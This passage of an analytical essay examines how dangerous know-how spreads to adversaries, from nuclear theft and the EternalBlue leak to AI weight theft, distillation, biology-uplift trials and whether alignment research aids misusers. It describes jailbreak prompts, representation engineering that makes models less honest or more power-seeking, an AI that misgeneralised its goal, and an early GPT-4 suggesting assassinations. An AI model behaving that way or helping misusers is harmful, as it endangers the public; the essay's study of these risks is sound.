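Buyers also need more than a seller can easily deliver. Libya reportedly paid over $100 million. It ordered parts for 10,000 advanced centrifuges, or about a million parts at roughly 100 each, and received blueprints for a bomb in late 2001 or early 2002. An analyst in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nonproliferation* says Libya had acquired a nearly "turn-key" system. But in October 2003 the authorities intercepted a ship carrying components for 1,000 centrifuges, and in December Libya gave up the programme, still without a weapon.

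The spread was not inevitable. Dutch intelligence started watching Khan soon after he took the job in 1972, and American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him so that they could keep monitoring him. Western agencies then apparently failed to notice when he switched from buying nuclear technology to selling it.

### Leak: EternalBlue

Software can spread much faster, because a copy is complete and costs nothing to make. EternalBlue was an exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows. eWeek reports that a group backed by the US National Security Agency (NSA) allegedly created it, and US officials have avoided confirming the connection. According to IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*, the agency reportedly used the tool for five years and warned Microsoft once it knew the tool had been stolen.

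Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. On 14 April, according to Boot.dev, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the EternalBlue exploit online. Nobody has publicly established who they were. On 12 May, 28 days later, a program called WannaCry began using EternalBlue to spread from computer to computer, locking people's files and demanding payment.

*Tally of losses from WannaCry cyber attack reaches $1 billion* (Johnson, 2017) reports that the attack affected 200,000 to 300,000 computers in at least 150 countries. The $1 billion is a security company's estimate for the first four days, and later estimates for the whole outbreak exceed $8 billion. These totals are rough because they depend on how one prices lost work. A second attack, NotPetya, followed in June. ITPro's *NotPetya ransomware* describes it as one of the worst cyberattacks on record.

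The US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya. If both attributions are right, two of America's main adversaries were using an American tool within eleven weeks of its publication. They only had to supply the rest of each malicious program. Criminals also adapted and sold other tools from the leak, although Fortune (2017) reported in May that these seemed less damaging.

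The lag for EternalBlue also depends heavily on the starting point. The worldwide attack came four weeks after the exploit was published, but about five years after the NSA reportedly first used it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, criticised governments for stockpiling flaws instead of disclosing them. In December, Fortune (2017) reported officials' reply that the government discloses most of the flaws its agencies find.

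### Independent rediscovery: public-key cryptography

Keeping a solution secret does not stop other people from solving the same problem. In the 1960s the British armed forces had trouble managing vast numbers of secret keys, because the sender and recipient of a coded message had to share a key in advance. James Ellis, who worked for the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, assumed like everyone else that sharing keys was unavoidable. He changed his mind after reading a proposal in a wartime report from the American telephone company Bell. The person receiving a call would add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the recipient would know what the noise was and could subtract it.

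Ellis realised that a recipient who takes part in the encryption does not need to share a secret with the sender. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he recalls that the question came to him in bed one night and that the proof took a few minutes. He wrote it up in January 1970 but had no practical method.

His colleague Clifford Cocks supplied one in November 1973. It was essentially RSA, the system from the toy example with 3, 11 and 33. The main difference is that the sender raises the message to the power of the published product. In the example, that means calculating 4³³ instead of 4³ before dividing by 33. With these small numbers, both versions happen to give the same remainder, 31. A few months later another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a related scheme, and he later devised a simpler way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line.

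GCHQ kept all this secret. The American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman announced the general idea in 1976, about six years after Ellis. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described RSA in April 1977, less than three and a half years after Cocks. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* says Diffie and Hellman did not know of the British work, which GCHQ disclosed only in 1997. Diffie accepts that the British invented public-key cryptography in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

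The secrecy gained GCHQ a few years at most, and it seems to have done little with them. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that the agency found the mathematics without seeing its significance. The method's great strength is that it lets strangers communicate securely, which soldiers in a chain of command rarely need to do. Robert Hannigan (2016), a later director of GCHQ, conceded in *Front doors and strong locks* that the agency had not been "instinctively keen to share". In terms of the inequality, withholding the solution delayed a large b (the benefit from honest use) and barely lowered r.

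Public-key cryptography is mainly a protective tool, but the hydrogen bomb, a weapon, followed a similar course. Fuchs had passed on an early American concept, which Beria's organisation gave to one Soviet group but not to another that included the physicist Andrei Sakharov. The first design the Soviet Union tested, in 1953, was Sakharov's. Holloway also believes that Soviet physicists worked out the more powerful two-stage design for themselves. In November 1955 they told their leaders that they did not know whether the Americans had thought of it.

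The Americans had tested a bomb of that kind in November 1952, three years before the Soviet test. The lag was shorter than for the first atomic bomb, even though nobody seems to have stolen the key idea. This doesn't show that spying is useless, because by 1952 the Soviet Union already had the reactors, the mines and an atomic bomb, and it knew that the Americans were working on something bigger. But it does suggest that secrecy delays a rival less when the rival already has everything except the idea.

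### Withholding: differential cryptanalysis

Some solutions stay secret for longer. In the early 1970s, a team at IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government adopted for civilian use in 1977. The designers knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called *differential cryptanalysis*, and built DES to resist it.

DES scrambles a message in sixteen rounds and mixes in part of the secret key each time. An attacker who doesn't know the key can't follow one message through the rounds, but can study how the difference between two messages changes. For example, 1011 and 1001 differ only in the third digit. Mixing in the key 0110 flips every digit where the key has a 1, which gives 1101 and 1111. These still differ only in the third digit, and any other key would have left the same difference. Other steps in each round do change the difference, but some changes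 are more common than others. With enough pairs of messages, the attacker can use those patterns to work out digits of the key.

Coppersmith (1994), one of the designers of DES, writes in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the IBM team knew the method by 1974. After discussions with the NSA, IBM decided not to publish the reasons for its design, because they would have revealed the method and weakened America's advantage over other countries in cryptography. Outside researchers came close to finding the method in 1988, and Sean Murphy published it in 1990, about 16 years after IBM had it. Eli Biham and Shamir soon applied it to DES. They found that an attacker would have to get the victim's own machine to encrypt about 160 trillion messages of the attacker's choosing, which made the attack impractical.

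This is close to the best result withholding can achieve, because everyone who used DES was protected against the attack without knowing it existed. Others did not have that protection, and the new techniques broke early versions of FEAL, a cipher designed by the Japanese company NTT. Secrecy also made people distrust DES. Schneier recalls in *The Legacy of DES* that the NSA altered the algorithm and cut the key to less than half its length, while nobody outside the agency had the expertise to judge the changes. Many people suspected a hidden weakness, and IBM could not show them the real reason without giving away the secret.

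Even this success is uncertain, because nobody outside the Soviet Union's code-breaking services can be sure that they did not find the method in, say, 1980. GCHQ's discoveries stayed hidden for more than twenty years, and a Soviet one could have too.

### What the cases have in common, and what is missing

| Case | Route | Diffusion lag | What the recipient still had to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
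| Atomic bomb, to the Soviet Union | Theft | 4 years from test to test | Uranium, reactors and a huge workforce |
| Centrifuges, to Pakistan | Theft | About 3.5 years to first enrichment | Parts from European suppliers, a plant and uranium |
| Centrifuges, to Iran | Sale | About 13 years to first drawings | A plant, uranium and many more machines |
| Centrifuges, to Libya | Sale | About 23 years to first machines, and never a weapon | Assembly, skilled staff and most of the machines it had ordered |
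| EternalBlue, to the makers of WannaCry | Leak | 28 days from publication | The rest of the malicious program |
| RSA, to the public | Rediscovery | About 3.5 years | The idea itself |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb, to the Soviet Union | Rediscovery | 3 years from test to test | The idea itself, as well as materials and industry |
| Differential cryptanalysis, to the public | Withheld, then rediscovery | About 16 years | The idea itself |

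How a solution reaches an adversary seems to matter less than what the adversary still lacks. Libya had a willing seller and plenty of money, but it got less in six years than WannaCry's makers got in four weeks.

Nearly everything in the table got out eventually, but that does not show how often secrets get out, because people write histories of famous leaks and cannot write about secrets they never learned. Suppose governments and companies hold 100 dangerous secrets, and 20 escape within ten years. If historians hear of all 20 but only eight of the other 80, they will know of 28 secrets and conclude that 71% escape, when the true figure is 20%.

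Official disclosure makes this worse. Ellis says that cryptographers normally reveal a secret only when keeping it has no further benefit, often because someone else has published it. An average of known lags is therefore too short, since it omits every secret that is still safe.

The record is also biased in the other direction, because some thefts and sales never come to light. Fuchs was exposed only because code-breakers eventually read wartime Soviet messages, and the Council on Foreign Relations' analyst says nobody knows who else bought from Khan. An adversary that never used a solution may still have received it. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) makes this point about Germany, which never built an atomic bomb. German officials might have known a good deal about the Allied project but not believed it, or not passed it to the right people.

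The cases are better evidence of what can happen than of how likely it is, so they can't be used to calculate r. They do show that r depends on the length of time considered. The chance that the Soviet Union would have a working bomb within a year of July 1945 was close to zero, but the chance within ten years was probably close to one, with or without Fuchs.

### How AI capabilities leave their developers

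An AI model's abilities are stored in its parameters, or *weights*, so anyone who steals the file containing them gets all of the model's abilities. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reports that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, has 744 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 1.5 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. A thief would still need powerful computers to run the model but would not have to build a centrifuge plant with a million parts, so in this respect stolen weights are more like EternalBlue than the plutonium bomb. Copying the file also leaves the original in place, so the developer may never notice the theft, and a lack of reported thefts would be weak evidence that none has happened.

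A rival can also learn from a model without taking the file. In *distillation*, a developer sends a model many questions, records the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. This requires only the access that customers have. Distillation copies what appears in the answers, so it may miss abilities that the original developer's safeguards keep out of them.

It is hard to prove from the outside that one model was distilled from another. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 "may be" an illegal distillation of two American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, did not respond to Axios, and the allegation remains unproven. Similar answers could come from similar training data. The dispute matters because limits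 on bulk access to a model's answers would slow only rivals who depend on them.

A competitor may build an equivalent, as the American cryptographers did. Sources disagree about how close GLM-5.2 came to the leading American models. Sivesind describes it as level with Claude Mythos, one of the most restricted, at finding software flaws. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is more cautious. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's overall hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was then about four months old. Both could be right, since finding flaws is only one part of hacking. Another Chinese company, 360 Technology, said in June 2026 that it had built its own version of Mythos, although a company's announcement is weak evidence.

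Once a competitor has an equivalent, the first developer no longer controls how long the capability is held back. In August 2026 Z.ai announced that its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would delay releasing the weights while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) puts the delay at two weeks.

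These comparisons cover only models that developers have released or announced. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), the former White House AI official David Sacks puts the American lead over China at six to nine months. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, suggests that nobody can be sure, because Chinese developers may well have very good models that they keep private. If they do, Chinese state hackers could have had a given capability months before any public test showed it.

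## What does an adversary need besides the solution?

Libya bought designs and machines from the Khan network but lacked many of their *complements*, the other things a buyer needs before a solution is useful. In the inequality, complements help determine u, the adversary's chance of using the solution successfully.

Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives a deliberately incomplete list of what a country needs to build nuclear weapons: enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, physicists, chemists, specialists in materials and electronics, computing power, money, somewhere to build and test, and institutions that can run a large construction project. Dennis then adds tacit knowledge. An adversary hiding from the police also needs secrecy, which tends to make everything else harder to get.

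How much a better solution helps depends on what the adversary lacks. In the safe-opening example, u was 0.4. Suppose that was the product of a 0.8 chance that somebody in the gang can work the device and a 0.5 chance that the gang gets enough time alone with the safe. A simpler device that anyone could work would raise u only to 0.5. But if the original device needed a trained engineer, and the gang had only a 0.1 chance of finding one, u would start at 0.05 and the same simplification would raise it tenfold, to 0.5.

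### A bomb on paper

After France tested a bomb in 1960 and became the fourth nuclear power, American analysts began to worry about the "Nth country", whichever came next. In the spring of 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California tried to learn how far such a country could get without access to secrets. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published the declassified records, the laboratory asked two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon from open sources. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

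The laboratory tried to keep them from learning anything by accident. They had to avoid classified material and could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because a committee member's reaction might have revealed that they were on the right track. They had a good library and some help with computing. By December 1966, after about three person-years of work, they had a final design detailed enough for a machine shop to make the parts. Dobson recalls that James Frank, a veteran weapons designer at the laboratory, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the scale of Hiroshima.

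The Nth Country Experiment is good evidence that by the mid-1960s the secrecy of the design was not much of an obstacle to able physicists. They knew that a bomb was possible, which the scientists at wartime Los Alamos had not known, and they could read two decades of published research on explosives and reactors. The experiment is weaker evidence about less able people. When somebody at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, since these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Nobody built the device, so the claim that it would have worked depends on the judgement of experts who saw the design. Government censors have removed most of the experts' reasoning from the published records.

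The physicists also didn't have to obtain any plutonium. An appendix to their report put the cost of a reactor and processing plants at around $60 million, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and the salaries of several hundred people. Wellerstein, in *Weekly Document 8 Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment 1967* (2012), points out that the physicists did not build a bomb, and that designing one on paper is far easier than producing the material and assembling the device without dying.

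Livermore's early history suggests that much can go wrong in turning a design into a weapon. When the laboratory opened in 1952, its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but according to Dennis their first two tests were duds. One explosion didn't bring down the tower that held the device. Dennis attributes the failures partly to a lack of tacit knowledge. But the laboratory was also trying unfamiliar designs and materials, which might have failed even with more experienced designers.

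### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientists and the intention to kill. It grew out of a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Bleek reports in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and then virology at doctoral level, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

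Between 1990 and 1993 the cult repeatedly tried to attack people with biological agents and, as far as anyone knows, harmed nobody. One member fell into a vat of what should have been a deadly toxin and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. The cult's nerve gas, sarin, did work. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) says that its two attacks, in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed 20 people and made thousands ill.

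The same organisation ran both programmes, so its wealth, its leader and its fear of the police cannot easily explain why one succeeded and the other failed. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whose team interviewed members of the cult, thinks the kind of skill each required mattered. He said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. The cult's biological chief knew about viruses but had little practical experience of bacteria. The cult could also get what it needed for chemical work more easily, so skill does not fully explain the difference.

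Secrecy made the shortage of skill worse. *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011) reprints the summary of Danzig's study, which explains that the cult's leaders did most of the important weapons work themselves. That kept the work secret but limited the skills they could draw on. Some leaders also exaggerated their progress to please the cult's head, Shoko Asahara. The police were remarkably lax but still disrupted the programmes, at least once without knowing it. Bleek recounts that when the police arrested three leaders in 1990 over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities.

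Aum's failure does not show that biological weapons are beyond the reach of every such group. Bleek thinks Aum failed as much through bungling as because the task was hard, and that a future group may be less inept. The cult probably never obtained a harmful strain, so the later stages of its plan were never properly tested, though Bleek expects they would have gone wrong too. But this is a single and very strange case, and because the cult kept trying after each failure, it eventually killed people with sarin.

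### Can people forget how to build the bomb?

If making a weapon depends on skills that people learn only by practice, those skills can disappear. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi developed this idea in a 1995 article, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996). They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully put into words. Most cyclists, for instance, can't explain how they stay upright.

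A skill can disappear with the last person who has it, whereas explicit knowledge is almost impossible to lose once enough people have copies. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that nuclear weapons could therefore be partly "uninvented", because if every country stopped designing and making them for perhaps two generations, later designers would still have the documents but would have to reinvent much of the craft.

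Some of MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence comes from Los Alamos. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, thought that three experienced people and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of designing a bomb. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, largely because practical problems that the physicists had expected to be simple turned out to be hard. MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version of their argument, they report that the designers insisted that computer programs of up to a million lines had not removed the need for human judgement. According to Dennis, it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer, and the United States had only about 50 fully experienced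 designers at the height of the Cold War.

They also point out that the Soviet Union and Britain each took longer to copy the bomb than the original project had taken, even though some British scientists had worked on that project. This is weaker evidence, because it is unclear how much of the time in either case went on relearning skills alone. Much of the Soviet delay came from uranium and reactors, and Britain also had to recreate much of what the Americans had built.

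MacKenzie and Spinardi concede three points. After Hiroshima, everyone knows that a bomb is possible, which makes governments readier to spend money on one and to persist when something fails. Many relevant skills would also survive in civil nuclear power and in ordinary military and industrial work. And they could not rule out that a crude weapon could be built without most of the craft. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, had argued in the 1970s that a group with the nuclear material could make one from readily available equipment and knowledge. In a later, more cautious analysis, Taylor and his co-authors wrote that the group would need experts in several fields and people with practical experience of the techniques. MacKenzie and Spinardi knew of nobody who had tried to build such a weapon.

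Another objection is that tacit knowledge doesn't always stay tacit. Dennis cites the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Now laboratories buy a machine and train people to use it, so PCR is much closer to a full solution than it used to be. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that buying equipment removes only part of the difficulty. Iraq bought a lot of equipment for its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, but still needed time to learn how to operate it.

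Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. MacKenzie and Spinardi similarly compare it to friction, and suggest that a slow attempt to rebuild nuclear weapons would give intelligence agencies more time to notice. This modest version of the thesis is easier to defend than the stronger one implied by the word "uninvent". *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a system of materials, skills, institutions and beliefs.

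Well-meaning governments would face the same difficulties. Some people hope that countries that had given up nuclear weapons could deter each other by being able to rebuild them quickly. But Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes a paper by the analyst Ford, which warns that it can be "terribly hard to re-learn" weapons design after a long absence.

Computers can also hide a lack of skill. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons for about three years from 1958, and one designer told MacKenzie and Spinardi that young people in particular came to believe their calculations once the "old timers" had left. A test after the pause showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated how ageing affected many of their weapons.

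### Does AI replace practical skill?

An AI model can explain a procedure, answer questions about it and look at a photograph of what went wrong, which is much of what an apprentice gets from a teacher. If that is enough to teach the skill, AI could greatly raise u for people who lack only the skill.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The study randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 had ordinary internet access. The other 77 also had the leading large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters off.

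The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together imitated the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small amounts of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and let them choose materials from an inventory. The assessors did not know which participants had used AI.

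The main measure was how many participants completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily explain a difference of one person, so the trial found no significant benefit from AI.

AI may still have made a difference. With only nine successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter of the rate without AI, or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the work proved much harder than they expected. They calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

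Several other results suggest a modest benefit:

- In the AI group, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, although it was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions.
- The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.
- The researchers tracked 22 steps across the last four tasks, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.
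- Pooling the data from all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it still includes no benefit at all, and they added this analysis after the trial because so few people had completed the tasks.

The results of the cell-growing task weaken the case that tacit knowledge is a reliable barrier. The researchers had expected the task to be difficult without a teacher, but more than half of the people without AI managed it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show careful hand technique. The models were least useful in assembling DNA, where they often gave the wrong sequences and materials. Those were failures of explicit knowledge, which a better model could correct without the user becoming more skilful.

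Novices gain much more from AI when the whole task is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about three and a half times. AI provided no clear benefit on a set of long written virology tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), which reviews both trials, suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

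The review also describes a reply to Hong and colleagues. The reply argues that such trials understate the risk because people exaggerate how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is, and that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. Better guidance would remove one cause of failure in the 2025 trial, but we still wouldn't know how many novices could follow the instructions.

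A newer trial is too small to settle the matter. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pre-launch test of whether the company's model Beam helped a novice plan a biological attack more than an existing model, Kimi K3, did. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Because the test compared Beam with another capable model, even a clear result would not have shown how much either adds to an ordinary internet search. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

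Developers have added safeguards without waiting for such trials. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did so for models they released in 2025, because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices who wanted biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as reaching the lower of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, which concerns known types of weapon. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic judged its newer Claude Mythos 5.2 below the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons.

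These judgements concern later models than the trial tested, but they wouldn't contradict it even if the models were the same. Hong and colleagues looked for proof that AI helps, and a range from 0.74 to 2.62 doesn't provide it. That range also doesn't prove that AI gives no help, which is the proof a cautious developer wants.

The trial is also weak evidence of what people could do with the models of late 2026. Most participants used models from the spring and summer of 2025, after only four hours of training in how to use them, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph. Hong and colleagues note that newer tools for biology make fewer errors with genetic sequences, and warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. But more capable models might not help novices much more if the remaining difficulty is manual skill. Participants who used AI more did not do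 better at growing cells, which suggests that more advice does not always help.

The participants also lacked the expertise of some of the people who would worry a government most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts could use AI to work in neighbouring fields. The head of Aum's biological programme, for example, was a virologist trying to grow bacteria. Such experts can recognise a bad answer and know what to ask next, so AI might help them more than it helps beginners. It might also help them less, if they already know most of what it can tell them, and we can't tell which from a trial of novices.

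AI might eventually remove the need for human skill by doing the handwork itself, as PCR machines did for one procedure, but that still seemed some way off in the first half of 2026. Scientists interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) said that AI could help draft parts of an experiment but could not match the judgement they exercise by sight, touch and even smell. *LabVLA* (2026) describes an early attempt to train AI to control laboratory robots, and says that a human operator still has to pick up the pipette and watch for the colour change. Real laboratories also have contamination, variable materials and unexpected faults that simplified tests leave out.

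A capable robot would remove only some of the obstacles. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a working laboratory and a stocked inventory, so their trial did not measure how hard either is to obtain. An adversary would have to obtain the money, equipment and materials without attracting attention.

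## Would an AI that reliably does what it is told be more dangerous in the wrong hands?

Adversaries also need helpers they can trust. A capable AI could supply some of the skills that Aum Shinrikyo's secretive leaders lacked, but only if it reliably did what they wanted.

Several writers have therefore argued that solving AI alignment would help adversaries along with everyone else. The argument has four steps:

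1. An AI that nobody can direct is of little use for carrying out a long plan, good or bad.
2. Alignment research makes AI easier to direct.
3. Some of the people who will direct it want to do serious harm.
4. Alignment research therefore makes those people more likely to succeed.

In the inequality, alignment raises u, the adversary's chance of success.

*Language Agents and Malevolent Design* (Yum 2024) describes an experiment that helps explain the first step. Researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys in a setting with many chests and few keys. When they moved it to one with many keys and few chests, it collected far more keys than it needed. It had apparently learned to collect keys rather than to open chests, a flaw that would make it equally unreliable for malicious and well-meaning users.

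Campolo's forum post *Criticism of the main framework in AI alignment* compares the argument with the usual case for alignment research, which is that future AIs may pursue goals their designers never intended and that research can make this rarer or less damaging. Campolo accepts this but adds that bad actors could use a controllable AI to bring about a terrible future or make their own values permanent. The same research then improves our prospects if the main danger is uncontrolled AI, but worsens them if the main danger is people misusing AI they can control.

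Campolo says the argument should worry people more if they think malevolent users are the more likely danger, and less if they think extinction is far worse than a long dystopia and that few bad actors want extinction. Campolo considers futures shaped by uncontrolled AI unlikely, but the post doesn't claim that alignment research is harmful on balance. One reader replied that some of the civilisations today's "bad actors" would create might still be better than extinction.

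### Aligned with whom?

The simplest version of the argument relies on the definition of alignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung attribute it to Friederich (2023), who points out that a completely aligned AGI tries, by definition, to do whatever its operators want. If the AGI is powerful enough to dominate humanity, its operators have that power too. Friederich expects that a near-monopoly on such a system would give a group far more power than any existing technology could.

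Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree that the danger is real, but not that it follows from the definition. They call the group whose goals the AI pursues the *alignment target*, or A. The AI gives no weight to the interests of anyone outside A, so there is no limit to how badly it may treat them. If an AGI in a village of 100 people serves only ten of them, for example, those ten can use it against the other 90. But if A includes all 100, nobody is outside it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung extend A to every being whose interests matter morally, so aligned AI by definition disregards nobody's moral claims.

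This reply shows that the argument from the definition fails as a proof, but a broad target doesn't remove conflicts between the people it covers. If 60 villagers want to divert a stream that the other 40 depend on, the AGI needs a method for deciding between them, and somebody has to choose that method. The ten people who already have their own AGI would also have a strong reason to keep it.

Whether anyone will build AI with such a broad target is an empirical question. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that companies have an incentive to serve paying users, and that both companies and states have an incentive to favour themselves. Even an AI that starts with a broad target may not keep it, because other people can retrain it with the same techniques.

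An early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 shows how much it matters whom a model is aligned with. According to Guest and colleagues, OpenAI first trained the model to be as helpful as possible to users, before training it to be harmless. A tester who used the early version reported that it tried to satisfy any request, however terrible. When the tester posed as an anti-AI radical, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. Guest and colleagues add that nobody has suggested OpenAI meant to release this version. In one sense it was better aligned with its user than the public version, which the later training had aligned more closely with OpenAI.

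Alignment also comes in degrees. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think an AI might be aligned well enough not to seize power but too poorly for anyone to use it in a catastrophic plot, and they advocate research towards that outcome. But an AI could also follow instructions well enough to help with one disastrous attack and still be liable to turn against everybody later.

A further distinction, credited to two 2024 papers by Green and Thornley, is between static and dynamic alignment. An AI is *statically* aligned with A if its goals match the goals A has now, whatever A wants later. It is *dynamically* aligned if its goals keep matching A's as A's goals change.

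Suppose a president asks an AI to help win an election honestly, then decides after a bad opinion poll to cancel the election instead. A dynamically aligned AI switches to the new plan, while a statically aligned one keeps working for an honest vote. But if the president first wants to cancel the election and later regrets it, the statically aligned AI carries on with the coup.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect dynamic alignment to allow more misuse, and more sophisticated misuse, because a user can revise the plan along the way. Static alignment makes misuse harder but can turn into misalignment as soon as people's goals change. They leave open whether current training produces dynamic or static alignment. Most developers combine training to follow arbitrary instructions, which looks dynamic, with training to match a fixed set of preferences, which looks static.

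### What alignment techniques do in practice

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung then look at particular techniques. The most familiar is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model and say which they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict those preferences, and the first model then learns to produce answers that the second rates highly. A variant called *constitutional AI* uses feedback from an AI instead of from people.

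Developers usually use these methods to make a model helpful, honest and harmless, but these aims can conflict. For example, a model that gives a helpful and honest answer to a dangerous request is not harmless. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that training for helpfulness and honesty makes a model more likely to spread hazardous information. Training for harmlessness counteracts this, but they think a model that wasn't helpful and honest would be much less dangerous to begin with.

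The methods also work for whoever does the training. If the people comparing answers always prefer the crueller one, the model learns to be cruel. The researchers who introduced constitutional AI wrote in 2022, in a passage that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote, that their method lowers the barrier to training models that behave as their creators intend, and so makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". They had good reason to know what their method could do, but they did not measure how much easier it made misuse.

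*Representation engineering* changes a model's behavior by altering its internal activity. Researchers first identify the patterns of activity that go with a trait such as honesty. They can then add those patterns while the model runs to make it more honest, or add the opposite ones to make it less so. The same method can increase or decrease a model's tendency to seek power.

Who can misuse a technique depends on the access it requires:

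| Method | Access it requires | Who usually has that access |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that trick a model into ignoring its training | Ordinary use | Every customer |
| Further training on new feedback or examples | Permission to train the model | The developer, and customers if the developer offers this |
| Representation engineering | The model's internal activity | The developer |

Someone who steals a model's weights, or downloads an open-weight model, can use all three. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore treat thieves much as they treat developers. They consider misuse by developers the most straightforward danger, because developers are experts at changing how AI behaves and a government could force them to do it.

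They worry least about *robustness*, which makes a model's behaviour stable in unfamiliar situations and when people try to trick it. Robustness research does not aim to give a model new goals, so they see no equally direct path from it to a misuse catastrophe. But a perfectly robust model is harder to redirect if its goals are bad. A dictator would also benefit from an AI that opponents could not trick.

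An aligned AI might refuse to help an adversary. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that a superhuman AI with a firm goal of resisting misuse would usually succeed, but they doubt that developers will build one. Customers may not want an assistant that resists their requests. Many safety researchers also want AI to be *corrigible*, meaning that people can correct it after it has been built. An adversary who gains control of a corrigible AI can "correct" it too. The worst combination would be an AI obedient enough to carry out a long plan but with gaps in its resistance to misuse. Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests, with mixed results.

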